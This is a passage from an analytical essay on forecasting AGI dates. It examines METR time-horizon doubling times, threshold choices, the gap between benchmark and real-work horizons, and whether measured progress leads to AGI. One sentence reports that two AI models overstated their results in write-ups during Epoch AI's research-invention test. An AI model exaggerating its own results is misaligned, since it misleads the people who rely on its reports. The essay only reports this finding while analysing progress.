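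A simpler explanation for the break is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the line was unusually flat before the break and unusually steep after it, and the sevenfold ratio exaggerates any change in the underlying pace. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

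The timing fits this explanation well. One way to test it is to see whether the fall slows once OpenAI has caught up. Another is to see whether other companies' losses bend at the same time, which outsiders can begin to check now that Kaplan has published Anthropic's curve. In the meantime, it would be a mistake to apply the factor of seven to the time horizon or the ECI.

### Could new tests have bent the lines?

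A rival explanation for the 2024 bend is that the tests changed. From 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's equation, scores on these benchmarks rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones.

Sharper tests are harmless if the equation is right, because the equation estimates each benchmark's sharpness separately. New benchmarks could still distort the index if they also measure a somewhat different ability. For example, reasoning models are especially good at multi-step problems, so adding many of these problems would tilt the index towards those models' strengths and make steady progress look like a speed-up.

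METR's tasks could produce a similar bend. The shortest ones require a single action, while the longer ones require many. Suppose a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on single actions goes up by only five points, but its chance of getting 20 in a row right rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would therefore raise scores slowly on the short tasks and much faster on the long ones. METR fits one curve to both kinds, so the horizon could bend upward as models progress from short tasks to long ones. If so, the ECI and the time horizon both bend upward in 2024 partly because they share a flaw.

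The straight line on WeirdML fits this explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and new tests could not have bent its line. But Epoch AI offers another reason for the straight line. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a real bend.

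The loss data are similarly ambiguous about 2024. Cotra and Denain fitted a single slow line through 2024 and 2025, using a fixed set of text that no new benchmark could affect. The absence of a bend there is what one would expect if new tests caused the bend elsewhere, but also if reinforcement learning caused it, since loss mostly doesn't reflect that training. New tests can't explain the 2026 break, but it came almost two years later and at one company.

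The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also have contributed to the bend, because models crossed it at about the same time. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. Horizons could have surged during those years without an equally large increase in ability.

That doesn't explain the pace since then, however. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of about 113 days. All of that growth was beyond the easy stretch. The difference between single actions and long chains could still explain some of it, because that difference would make the line steeper for as long as models are working through the chains.

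A decisive test would run old and new models on the same set of problems. The problems would range widely enough in difficulty to separate all the models, and would require the same mix of skills at every difficulty level. Nobody has run such a test. Progress probably did speed up in 2024, but by less than the 90% estimated from the ECI.

### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis in November to carry the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

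The horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The confidence intervals widened by 14%.

If every horizon is off by the same factor, the slope stays the same, but the line shifts and the forecast date changes. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace. A working month is 4.4 doublings away, so a 10% error in the doubling time changes that date by less than two months. The error in the horizon matters more for a threshold that close, while the 10% error would matter more for one 20 doublings away.

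ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the slope would be wrong. The analysis also deals only with human times, so it can't rule out errors from the choice of tasks or start date. METR's own change of tasks in January had already moved the doubling time since 2023 by twice as much.

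### Start dates and release dates

Suppose that a measure doubles every six months for two years and every three months in the third year, and that a new model comes out every six months. A line fitted to all three years gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, while a line fitted to the third year alone gives three months. Both calculations are correct, but a forecaster who reports only one of them hides the most important choice in the analysis, which is which years to include.

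Short windows also give unstable estimates. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's line through models since 2024, on the same original tasks, gave 109 days. METR had a few more months of models by then, which can make a large difference in such a short window.

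The simplest check is to refit the line from every plausible start date and plot the doubling time against the start date. If the doubling time levels off, there is a stable recent pace to extrapolate. If it keeps shrinking as the start date moves later, as it does in METR's table, either progress is still accelerating or the newest points are making the line steeper. Refitting without those points helps to distinguish the two.

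The frequency of releases has a smaller effect. Each model counts once in an ordinary fit, so a year with twelve releases has more influence than a year with two. In the invented example, monthly releases in the third year would shorten the overall doubling time from 4.7 months to 4.5. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster when a forecaster selects only record-setting models, because more attempts give more chances for a lucky score to set a record. Forecasters can check for such effects as Epoch AI did, by drawing lines between successive records and using a value for every day.

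Another problem with release dates is that companies take turns in the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, breaks the ECI down by company. The 2024 bend reflects a rough doubling of OpenAI's pace, after which OpenAI overtook its rivals and came to define the industry's line. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so it would be wrong to multiply the two factors and expect it to be moving four times as fast.

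This matters for the acceleration most widely discussed in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little beyond the graph.

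Even that graph can be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with only public models, with only the Opus family, and with only the largest family available at each date. The points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues in its assessment against a jump alone, so both readings include some acceleration. But a forecast that extends the line for several years would depend heavily on whether the pace had risen by 63% or by 100%.

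### The newest model

The last point on a line has more influence on the slope than one in the middle, and in time-horizon data it is also the least certain. Suppose that models come out every two months, the true doubling time is four months, and an error doubles the newest model's estimated horizon. The fitted doubling time drops to 3.9 months with 20 models and to 2.9 months with five.

For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

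METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis moved Opus 4.6's 50% horizon a lot. Excluding tasks with public solutions lowered it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few machine learning research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to nine hours despite the better record, because failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve and stretching it to the right.

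These choices greatly affect the apparent pace. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, about ten weeks apart, METR's published horizons imply a doubling time of eight weeks. With the lower figure for Opus 4.6 and little change to the figure for Opus 4.5, the doubling time is more than four months. Two models are too few to estimate a trend, but people often react to a new release as if they were enough.

The 80% horizon provides another check, because a real speed-up should usually appear at both success rates. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6, which looked extraordinary on the 50% graph, lay almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% graph. The 80% figures have errors too, and METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double them. Still, a jump that appears at only one success rate is a reason to wait for the next few models before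 changing the slope.

These checks leave a doubling time for the time horizon of between about three and seven months. About four months fits the period since 2023 best. The seven-month figure is relevant only if the faster pace proves temporary, and fitting different curves to the data can't show whether it will.

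## Deciding what point on the graph would count as AGI

The doubling time determines how steeply the line climbs. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must also choose the height on the graph that counts as AGI. People rarely argue for the height they pick. Many use a round unit of working time, such as a month or a year. Others label the vertical axis with stages of human education and use those labels to decide where AGI begins.

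### Aschenbrenner's school levels

The best-known example of labelling the axis is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AGI by 2027. His chart had two vertical axes. The left one showed effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. The right one showed human levels, with GPT-2 (2019) at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) at that of a smart high schooler. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) describes the next step of the argument, which is that increasing compute by the same multiple again would produce a model at the level of a top graduate student or better.

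The left axis measures compute, but the date of AGI depends on the right axis, which compares models to people without measuring the distance between levels. One jump took four years, so if an AI researcher is one jump beyond a high schooler, the line reaches that level in 2027. If the distance is two jumps, the line reaches it in 2031, and if it's three, in 2035. We can't tell from compute which distance is correct.

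Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objected to this. In *AGI by 2027?*, he wrote that the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion" and called the numbers and their relation to human levels "arbitrary, verging on make-believe". He also denied that GPT-4 belonged where Aschenbrenner had put it. GPT-4 could write an average term paper, he argued, but smart high schoolers enter science fairs with original ideas and build computer systems on their own, and he knew of no case where GPT-4 had done either. Kannegieter added that models beat high schoolers at some tasks and fail at others that any teenager can do, so putting both on a single axis hides these differences. Aschenbrenner had conceded that the comparison was "difficult and flawed".

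Marcus was right about the axis, but his claim about the pace has aged badly. He could not think of a measure on which the models of 2024 had improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on the models of 2020, and he concluded that progress was already behind Aschenbrenner's curve. The best time horizon has since risen from GPT-4's roughly four minutes to about a working week, an increase of about 600-fold. A forecast can have a reasonable slope even if its threshold is arbitrary, so the two are worth criticising separately.

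### A month, a year or a century of work

The time horizon at least has units that people can connect to jobs. A common threshold is one working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to month-long tasks in their original paper, partly because a month of expert work can be enough to start a company or make a scientific discovery. Few jobs require anyone to work longer than a month without checking in with somebody, so a system that could do any month of cognitive work could do most cognitive jobs.

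A threshold of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would include projects whose parts depend on each other over a longer period. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built forecasting models with thresholds far longer than a year. These make sense as a correction for the possibility that test tasks are much tidier than real work, even though hardly anyone spends decades on a single task. If the test tasks are that much tidier, a system may need an extremely long horizon on the test before it can handle ordinary projects outside it.

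There is also a case for a threshold below one month. Cotra points out that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project often goes better with a design document and a separate piece for each worker, and projects that take years of labour nearly always split into milestones. If this pattern holds for even the largest projects, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

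Cotra thinks splitting a long project into short tasks probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that no ticketing system records, and dividing a six-month project well enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. If so, the threshold for a six-month project is the two months of planning, still well short of six. METR's graph already excludes the simplest form of splitting, because it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

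The threshold needs a success rate as well as a task length. A system with a 50% horizon of a given length usually succeeds consistently on some tasks of about that length and fails consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a system with a 167-hour horizon had the same pattern, it would always fail on about a third of month-long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly all cognitive work". Requiring 80% success instead adds two to two and a half doublings, because 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than 50% ones. Those doublings would take seven to nine months at the faster pace and 14 to 18 at the slower one.

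The human times also need some correction. METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, but a one-month threshold shouldn't be multiplied by that factor. A newcomer may need ten times as long as a maintainer for a twenty-minute fix, because nearly all of the time goes on learning the code, but might finish a month-long project in two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field. For a one-month threshold, a correction of one to two and a half doublings seems about right.

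Companies sometimes state thresholds as job titles instead. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. These figures don't contradict the September claim, because the definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate. But that omission means a bet on "research intern by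 September 2026" would have been hard to settle.

### The dates each threshold gives

For any threshold, the date is:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. To reach a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, that would take 13.7 months, until around April 2027.

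The lower half of the table starts from METR's newest value. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that value as about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which we treat as 40 hours. The last column uses 100 working years as a round example of a very long threshold.

| Start | Months per doubling | 80 hours | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | 100 years (200,000 hours) |
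|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.6 | December 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 | September 2027 | April 2028 | mid-2030 | April 2034 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 | March 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 | June 2027 | February 2028 | March 2030 | January 2034 |

Two people who agree completely about METR's graph can still give AGI dates several years apart if they choose different thresholds. Modest errors in the threshold matter less than errors in the slope, but the disagreements here are large. Going from a month to 100 years multiplies the threshold by 1,200, which adds about three years at the faster pace and six at the slower one. By contrast, halving the pace delays the one-month date by only a year.

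The starting values are also less certain than the table suggests. At the faster pace, the top of Opus 4.6's interval (66 hours) puts the one-month crossing in July 2026, which has already passed, and the bottom (5.3 hours) puts it in August 2027. The November value is uncertain for another reason, which Faisal notes: most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates.

The two starting points also don't fit together very well. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months from February would have passed 70 hours by late November, and one that doubled every seven months would have reached about 30. The reported week lies between them. The February estimate may have been too high, the tasks have changed, and GPT-6 Astra came out before METR published its result, so its row should start earlier. The mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed. The best remedy is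 to start from the fitted line's value on a given day, which averages over many models, rather than from the newest model.

### Does anyone know which height matters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that exercises like this table can't work. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's website, they accept that a line that has been steady for years will often stay steady for another year or two. But forecasters want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches its 2027 height, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to work that out from the height itself.

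Their example is perplexity. People can plot it and project it forward, but nobody can say in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess. People have to "run the AI and find out". The same is true of the level at which an AI could kill everyone, the threshold that most concerns them. They add that better algorithms could make the graph irrelevant anyway.

This is a very strong objection to forecasts based on pretraining loss or the ECI, because neither number shows which tasks a model can do. It is weaker against forecasts based on the time horizon, which are fairly specific. Projecting a 167-hour horizon means predicting that a system will complete about half of month-long software tasks like METR's. Yudkowsky and Soares's problem still applies when a forecaster has to decide whether such a system is AGI. That requires guessing how a horizon on tidy software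 tasks relates to the rest of cognitive work, and the range from 80 hours to 100 years suggests there is little agreement on this.

The objection also doesn't favour late dates. If nobody knows the right threshold, AGI may need less than a one-month horizon, as Cotra's argument about dividing up projects suggests, or far more than a year. It is sensible to spread the forecast over several thresholds, with a weight on each. Even a threshold that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand can narrow the date, because that is only ten doublings, so Yudkowsky and Soares's refusal to predict dates at all seems too strong.

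### Benchmark hours and office hours

One better-informed way to choose a threshold is to measure AI systems' horizon in ordinary work and compare it with their horizon on tests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published some data of this kind about their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's figures come from the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared them with popular projections, using horizons at 80% success. Most of his benchmark figures were time horizons estimated from ECI scores rather than measured by METR. The table shows how many times longer these figures were than the horizons inside each company.

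| Projection | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Same model's ECI score, converted | 33 | 41 |
| Best model on September 1, converted (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Faisal puts the in-house horizons behind these ratios at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, though the 133-fold ratio implies a central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. So a system that seems on paper to be reliable for a day's work could be trusted in the office with a task of about 15 minutes.

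The low figures in the table are better evidence than the high ones. The 33 and 41 come from comparing a model with itself. The 133 and 177 come from comparing the models that OpenAI and Google staff were using with the best model anywhere, so they mix the gap between tests and work with the gap between companies. In an addendum, Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and he criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. If it is ahead, its lead could explain some of the difference between 33 and 133, but it could not explain the 33 itself.

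Another objection, which has some force, is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. METR's newest horizon is about 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in earlier models, it is between about 7 and 10 hours, well below the 26.7 hours Naam got by conversion. That is roughly 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes, close to the ratio from his comparison of models with themselves. The conversion from the ECI probably inflated the larger ratios.

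The remaining objection is that some real requests are impossible, which especially affects the 80% horizon. Humans have completed most of METR's tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and it will manage that only on very short tasks. If 20% are impossible, it must succeed on all the others. The effect is smaller for the 50% horizon, where 15% impossible requests would mean the agent must succeed on 59% of the possible ones.

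As a rough check, Udinmwen reported that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If these are the same kind of tasks as Naam's, the agents have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A working week is about 18 times as long. That gap is still large but much smaller than a factor of 133, which suggests that agents in the office fail on a fair number of tasks of every length.

Part of the remaining gap may come from measuring task length differently. OpenAI and Google may have counted how long a task would take their own researchers, who know the code, while METR counts how long it takes people new to the job. A task that takes a maintainer 12 minutes could take a contractor one to three and a half hours. Adjusting for this difference would shrink the gap, but it wouldn't make the agents any more useful to the people they work for.

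None of these corrections eliminates the gap. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. A threshold of one working month is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which kind of work it covers.

### A constant gap and a widening one

If benchmark horizons are always 133 times too long, correcting them delays the crossing but doesn't change the slope of the line. Dividing every horizon by 133 has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by 133, which adds 7.1 doublings. That delays the crossing by about 25 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about four years if each takes seven months. At the faster pace, the one-month crossing in the first row of the table would move from April 2027 to about May 2029. With the better-supported ratio of 33, the delay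 at that pace is 18 months.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would be much worse for the forecast. If the benchmark horizon doubles every *D* months and the gap doubles every *G* months, the horizon in real work doubles every 1 ÷ (1/*D* − 1/*G*) months. Starting from 12 minutes, the wait until an 80% horizon of one working month in real work would be:

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doubling time in real work | Wait |
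|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.6 months | 35 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 5.1 months | 50 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 9 months | 87 months |

If the gap grew as fast as the benchmark horizon, the horizon in real work would not grow, and the line on METR's graph could rise for years without AI getting any closer to AGI.

The evidence that the gap is widening is thin so far. Naam found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But METR's trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, grows only 2.2-fold in four months. For the gap with that trend to triple, OpenAI's in-house horizon would have had to shrink by more than a quarter, and Naam found that it grew. The projection he used must therefore have been rising faster than METR's trend, which accounts for some of the widening.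 Four months at one company is also a very short record, and staff may have begun to hand over harder work as they came to trust the agents. A forecaster should allow for a gap of about 30 times now, and wait for at least a year of such data before changing the slope.

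## Speed and direction: whether the measured progress leads to AGI

A forecaster who has chosen a slope and a threshold still has to link the measure to AGI. If AGI requires an ability that the graph doesn't track, faster progress may only mean that a system reaches the threshold sooner without being AGI.

### The monkey and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of AI's earliest critics, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that a first success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that every later improvement counts as progress towards it. He credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to doubt that the field's early successes would lead to its final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing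 on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where it is the first of four fallacies that she blames for overconfident predictions about AI.

A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch, but it can't climb past the top, and going further takes a rocket, which isn't built on anything learned from climbing. Someone who recorded the monkey's height every minute could still fit a straight line closely and extend it to predict when the monkey would reach the moon. If the monkey sped up, the predicted date would move earlier. The prediction would be wrong even though height is a relevant measure, since landing on the moon requires gaining height.

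Computer chess is the standard real example of measured progress that did not lead to AGI. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on the Second Thoughts site, recalls that people once expected a machine to need mastery of "thinking" before it could play chess, because the only known chess players were general-purpose intelligences. Then programmers built decent chess programs that worked by searching through possible moves. It became clear only in hindsight that computer chess did not imply AGI was imminent. A forecaster could have drawn a clean trend from decades of chess ratings, with units and a human threshold, and machines passed the world champion in 1997.

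The essay also explains why a run of successes can be weaker evidence than it looks. A tennis player who wins the French Open, Wimbledon and the US Open is very impressive, but those wins don't suggest that the player could win the Tour de France. In 2023, AI systems were matching people at handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and writing short pieces of code. The essay counts these as many examples of a single accomplishment, because a new employee could do any of them in the first five minutes on the job, without revising anything.

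Agents now revise their own work over tasks that take people days, so one of the two things that the 2023 successes had in common no longer limits AI. The comparison with chess also fits less well now, because a chess program improved only at chess, while a new language model is usually better than the last one at code, translation and law exams. The first-step fallacy is a good reason to ask whether today's progress leads to AGI, but answering that question requires looking at the abilities themselves.

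### The slowest ability sets the date

Suppose AGI requires several abilities and a system must have all of them. Each ability *i* stands at *h*ᵢ, has a threshold *H*ᵢ and doubles every *D*ᵢ months. The wait for AGI is then the longest of the individual waits:

wait = max over *i* of *D*ᵢ × log₂(*H*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ)

Here is an invented example with three abilities.

| Ability | Doublings to go | Months per doubling | Months to threshold |
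|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Research judgment | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Learning on the job | 3 | 24 | 72 |

Suppose AGI requires several abilities, and the last to reach its threshold is learning on the job, after 72 months. If progress on software tasks becomes twice as fast, that ability reaches its threshold after four months instead of eight, but AGI still takes 72. A forecaster who watches only the software graph would see a dramatic acceleration, even though the AGI date hasn't changed.

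Combining the abilities into one index doesn't solve the problem. The three abilities gain 3, 1 and 0.5 doublings a year, an average of 1.5, and need three more doublings on average. An index that weights them equally would therefore reach its threshold in 24 months, four years too early. When software speeds up, the index reaches it in about 14 months. An average lets a surplus in one ability make up for a shortage in another, but AGI, as defined here, requires enough of each.

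The argument also lowers the probability of AGI. If each of three required abilities has a 50% chance of reaching its threshold by 2030, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 12.5%. Each would need a chance of about 79% to bring the overall chance to 50%. If the three always succeed or fail together, the overall chance is 50%. The forecast therefore depends almost as much on how correlated the abilities are as on how fast each one improves.

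The argument has limits. One ability can sometimes substitute for another, as search replaced a grandmaster's judgment in chess, and an agent that keeps good notes may work well despite a poor memory. Because the definition requires *nearly* all cognitive work, an ability that only a few occupations need can also lag without delaying AGI. And the slowest ability may not matter for forecasts of economic effects, since a system that does most office work would transform the economy even if it could never write a good novel.

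A more serious objection is that progress in the fast abilities may speed up progress in the slow ones. Suppose that once the system in the table reaches the software threshold, it does enough of the engineering in AI research to halve the other two doubling times. By month 8, learning on the job has gained a third of a doubling. The remaining 2.67 doublings take 12 months each, so AGI arrives in month 40 instead of month 72. This possible speedup is why so many forecasters watch the automation of AI research. Even then, doubling the pace of software progress brings AGI forward by only another two months, to month 38. Nearly all the gain comes from automation speeding up the slow abilities, and the software graph doesn't measure that effect.

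### Where progress is slower

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A computer can test code in seconds, so a developer can have a model attempt a coding problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take a year and produces only one grade, which people may dispute. This is the main reason to expect models to improve faster at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones.

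It also means that tests and training favour the same tasks. As Second Thoughts pointed out in 2024, people test AI on passing the bar exam rather than on practising law, because the exam is self-contained and has right and wrong answers, and these are also the easiest tasks to train an AI on. So the popular graphs sample most heavily from the kind of work where progress is fastest. Epoch AI attached a similar warning to its own finding of acceleration: the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly targeted, and harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. (WeirdML, which recent training has not targeted, shows no clear bend.)

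METR found the same divide in its own testing. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program or searching for vulnerabilities, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

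METR's November update included tasks meant to test judgment directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two statements are hard to reconcile, since a design above the bar should be of at least some use. METR's ratings are the better guide for a forecast because they show improvement over a year, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a slope or a doubling time.

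In another of the November tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's earlier tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, summarised in September (METR, 2026), included a similar conceptual reasoning benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can work when nobody knows the right answers. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. They reasoned that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on which objections to a particular defence of it are good. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, and models are tested on whether they give similar ratings.

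One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that her beliefs about what people ought to do are true. The three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "focused" and "devastating".

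Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models, with and without the written reasoning that helped so much on mathematics and code. Reasoning improved results in six pairs, worsened them in three and made no difference in one, and the changes were generally small compared with the margin of error. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. The models were from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may reason better about philosophical questions. But if the guess is right, written reasoning, one of the main causes of the recent acceleration, did very little for this ability.

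Inventing something new is another plausible weak point. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a bad sign for open-ended research, which may have no automatic score to expose such exaggeration.

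The 15% is easy to misread, though, because Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had already worked, and only a small share of what researchers try succeeds. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. A test like this also soon becomes outdated. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task, but they already knew about the method, so we can't tell from their results how much better models have become at inventing. To draw a trend, forecasters would need a supply of unpublished discoveries to test models on.

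In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. Much of the evidence fits their description, including the much shorter horizons that Naam found in companies' internal data. But a growing gap doesn't by itself delay AGI. If verifiable skills double every four months and open-ended ones every twelve, the gap grows without limit while both approach their thresholds for AGI. The date depends on how far the slower ability is from its own threshold, not on how far it is behind the faster one.

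### Where abilities rise together

Models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. The ECI depends on this, because a single score for each model would fit the benchmarks very badly if abilities were largely separate.

Any two things that improve over time will look correlated. Newer models are better at both code and law, for example, but the two skills might be otherwise unrelated. One way to test this is to compare models released on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes in August 2025, and Cooper and colleagues measured how often each ranked philosophy critiques in the wrong order, weighting every mistake by how far apart the human ratings were. The stronger models did better even though the release date was the same, with an error of 0.080 for the full model, 0.103 for the mini version and 0.152 for the nano version, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

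The same scores show that this ability, which is about as hard to verify as any, has improved a lot. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 had an error of 0.152, 12% lower than chance. GPT-5's error, 19 months later, was 54% lower than chance. Some of this improvement could be an artefact. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques in the dataset, so a model might score well by recognising their style. One person, Emery Cooper, also supplied about two thirds of the ratings. But recognising style is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

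Correlation between abilities rules out the most pessimistic version of the first-step fallacy, in which progress on code leaves other abilities unchanged. But it doesn't refute the slowest-ability argument, because two abilities can be perfectly correlated even when one doubles every four months and the other every two years.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that research judgment is improving quickly. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures the last two. The benchmark has eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every model works with the same agent, so being a good programmer gives no advantage.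 The model then decides what to try next, and continues until it has used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip or five days have passed.

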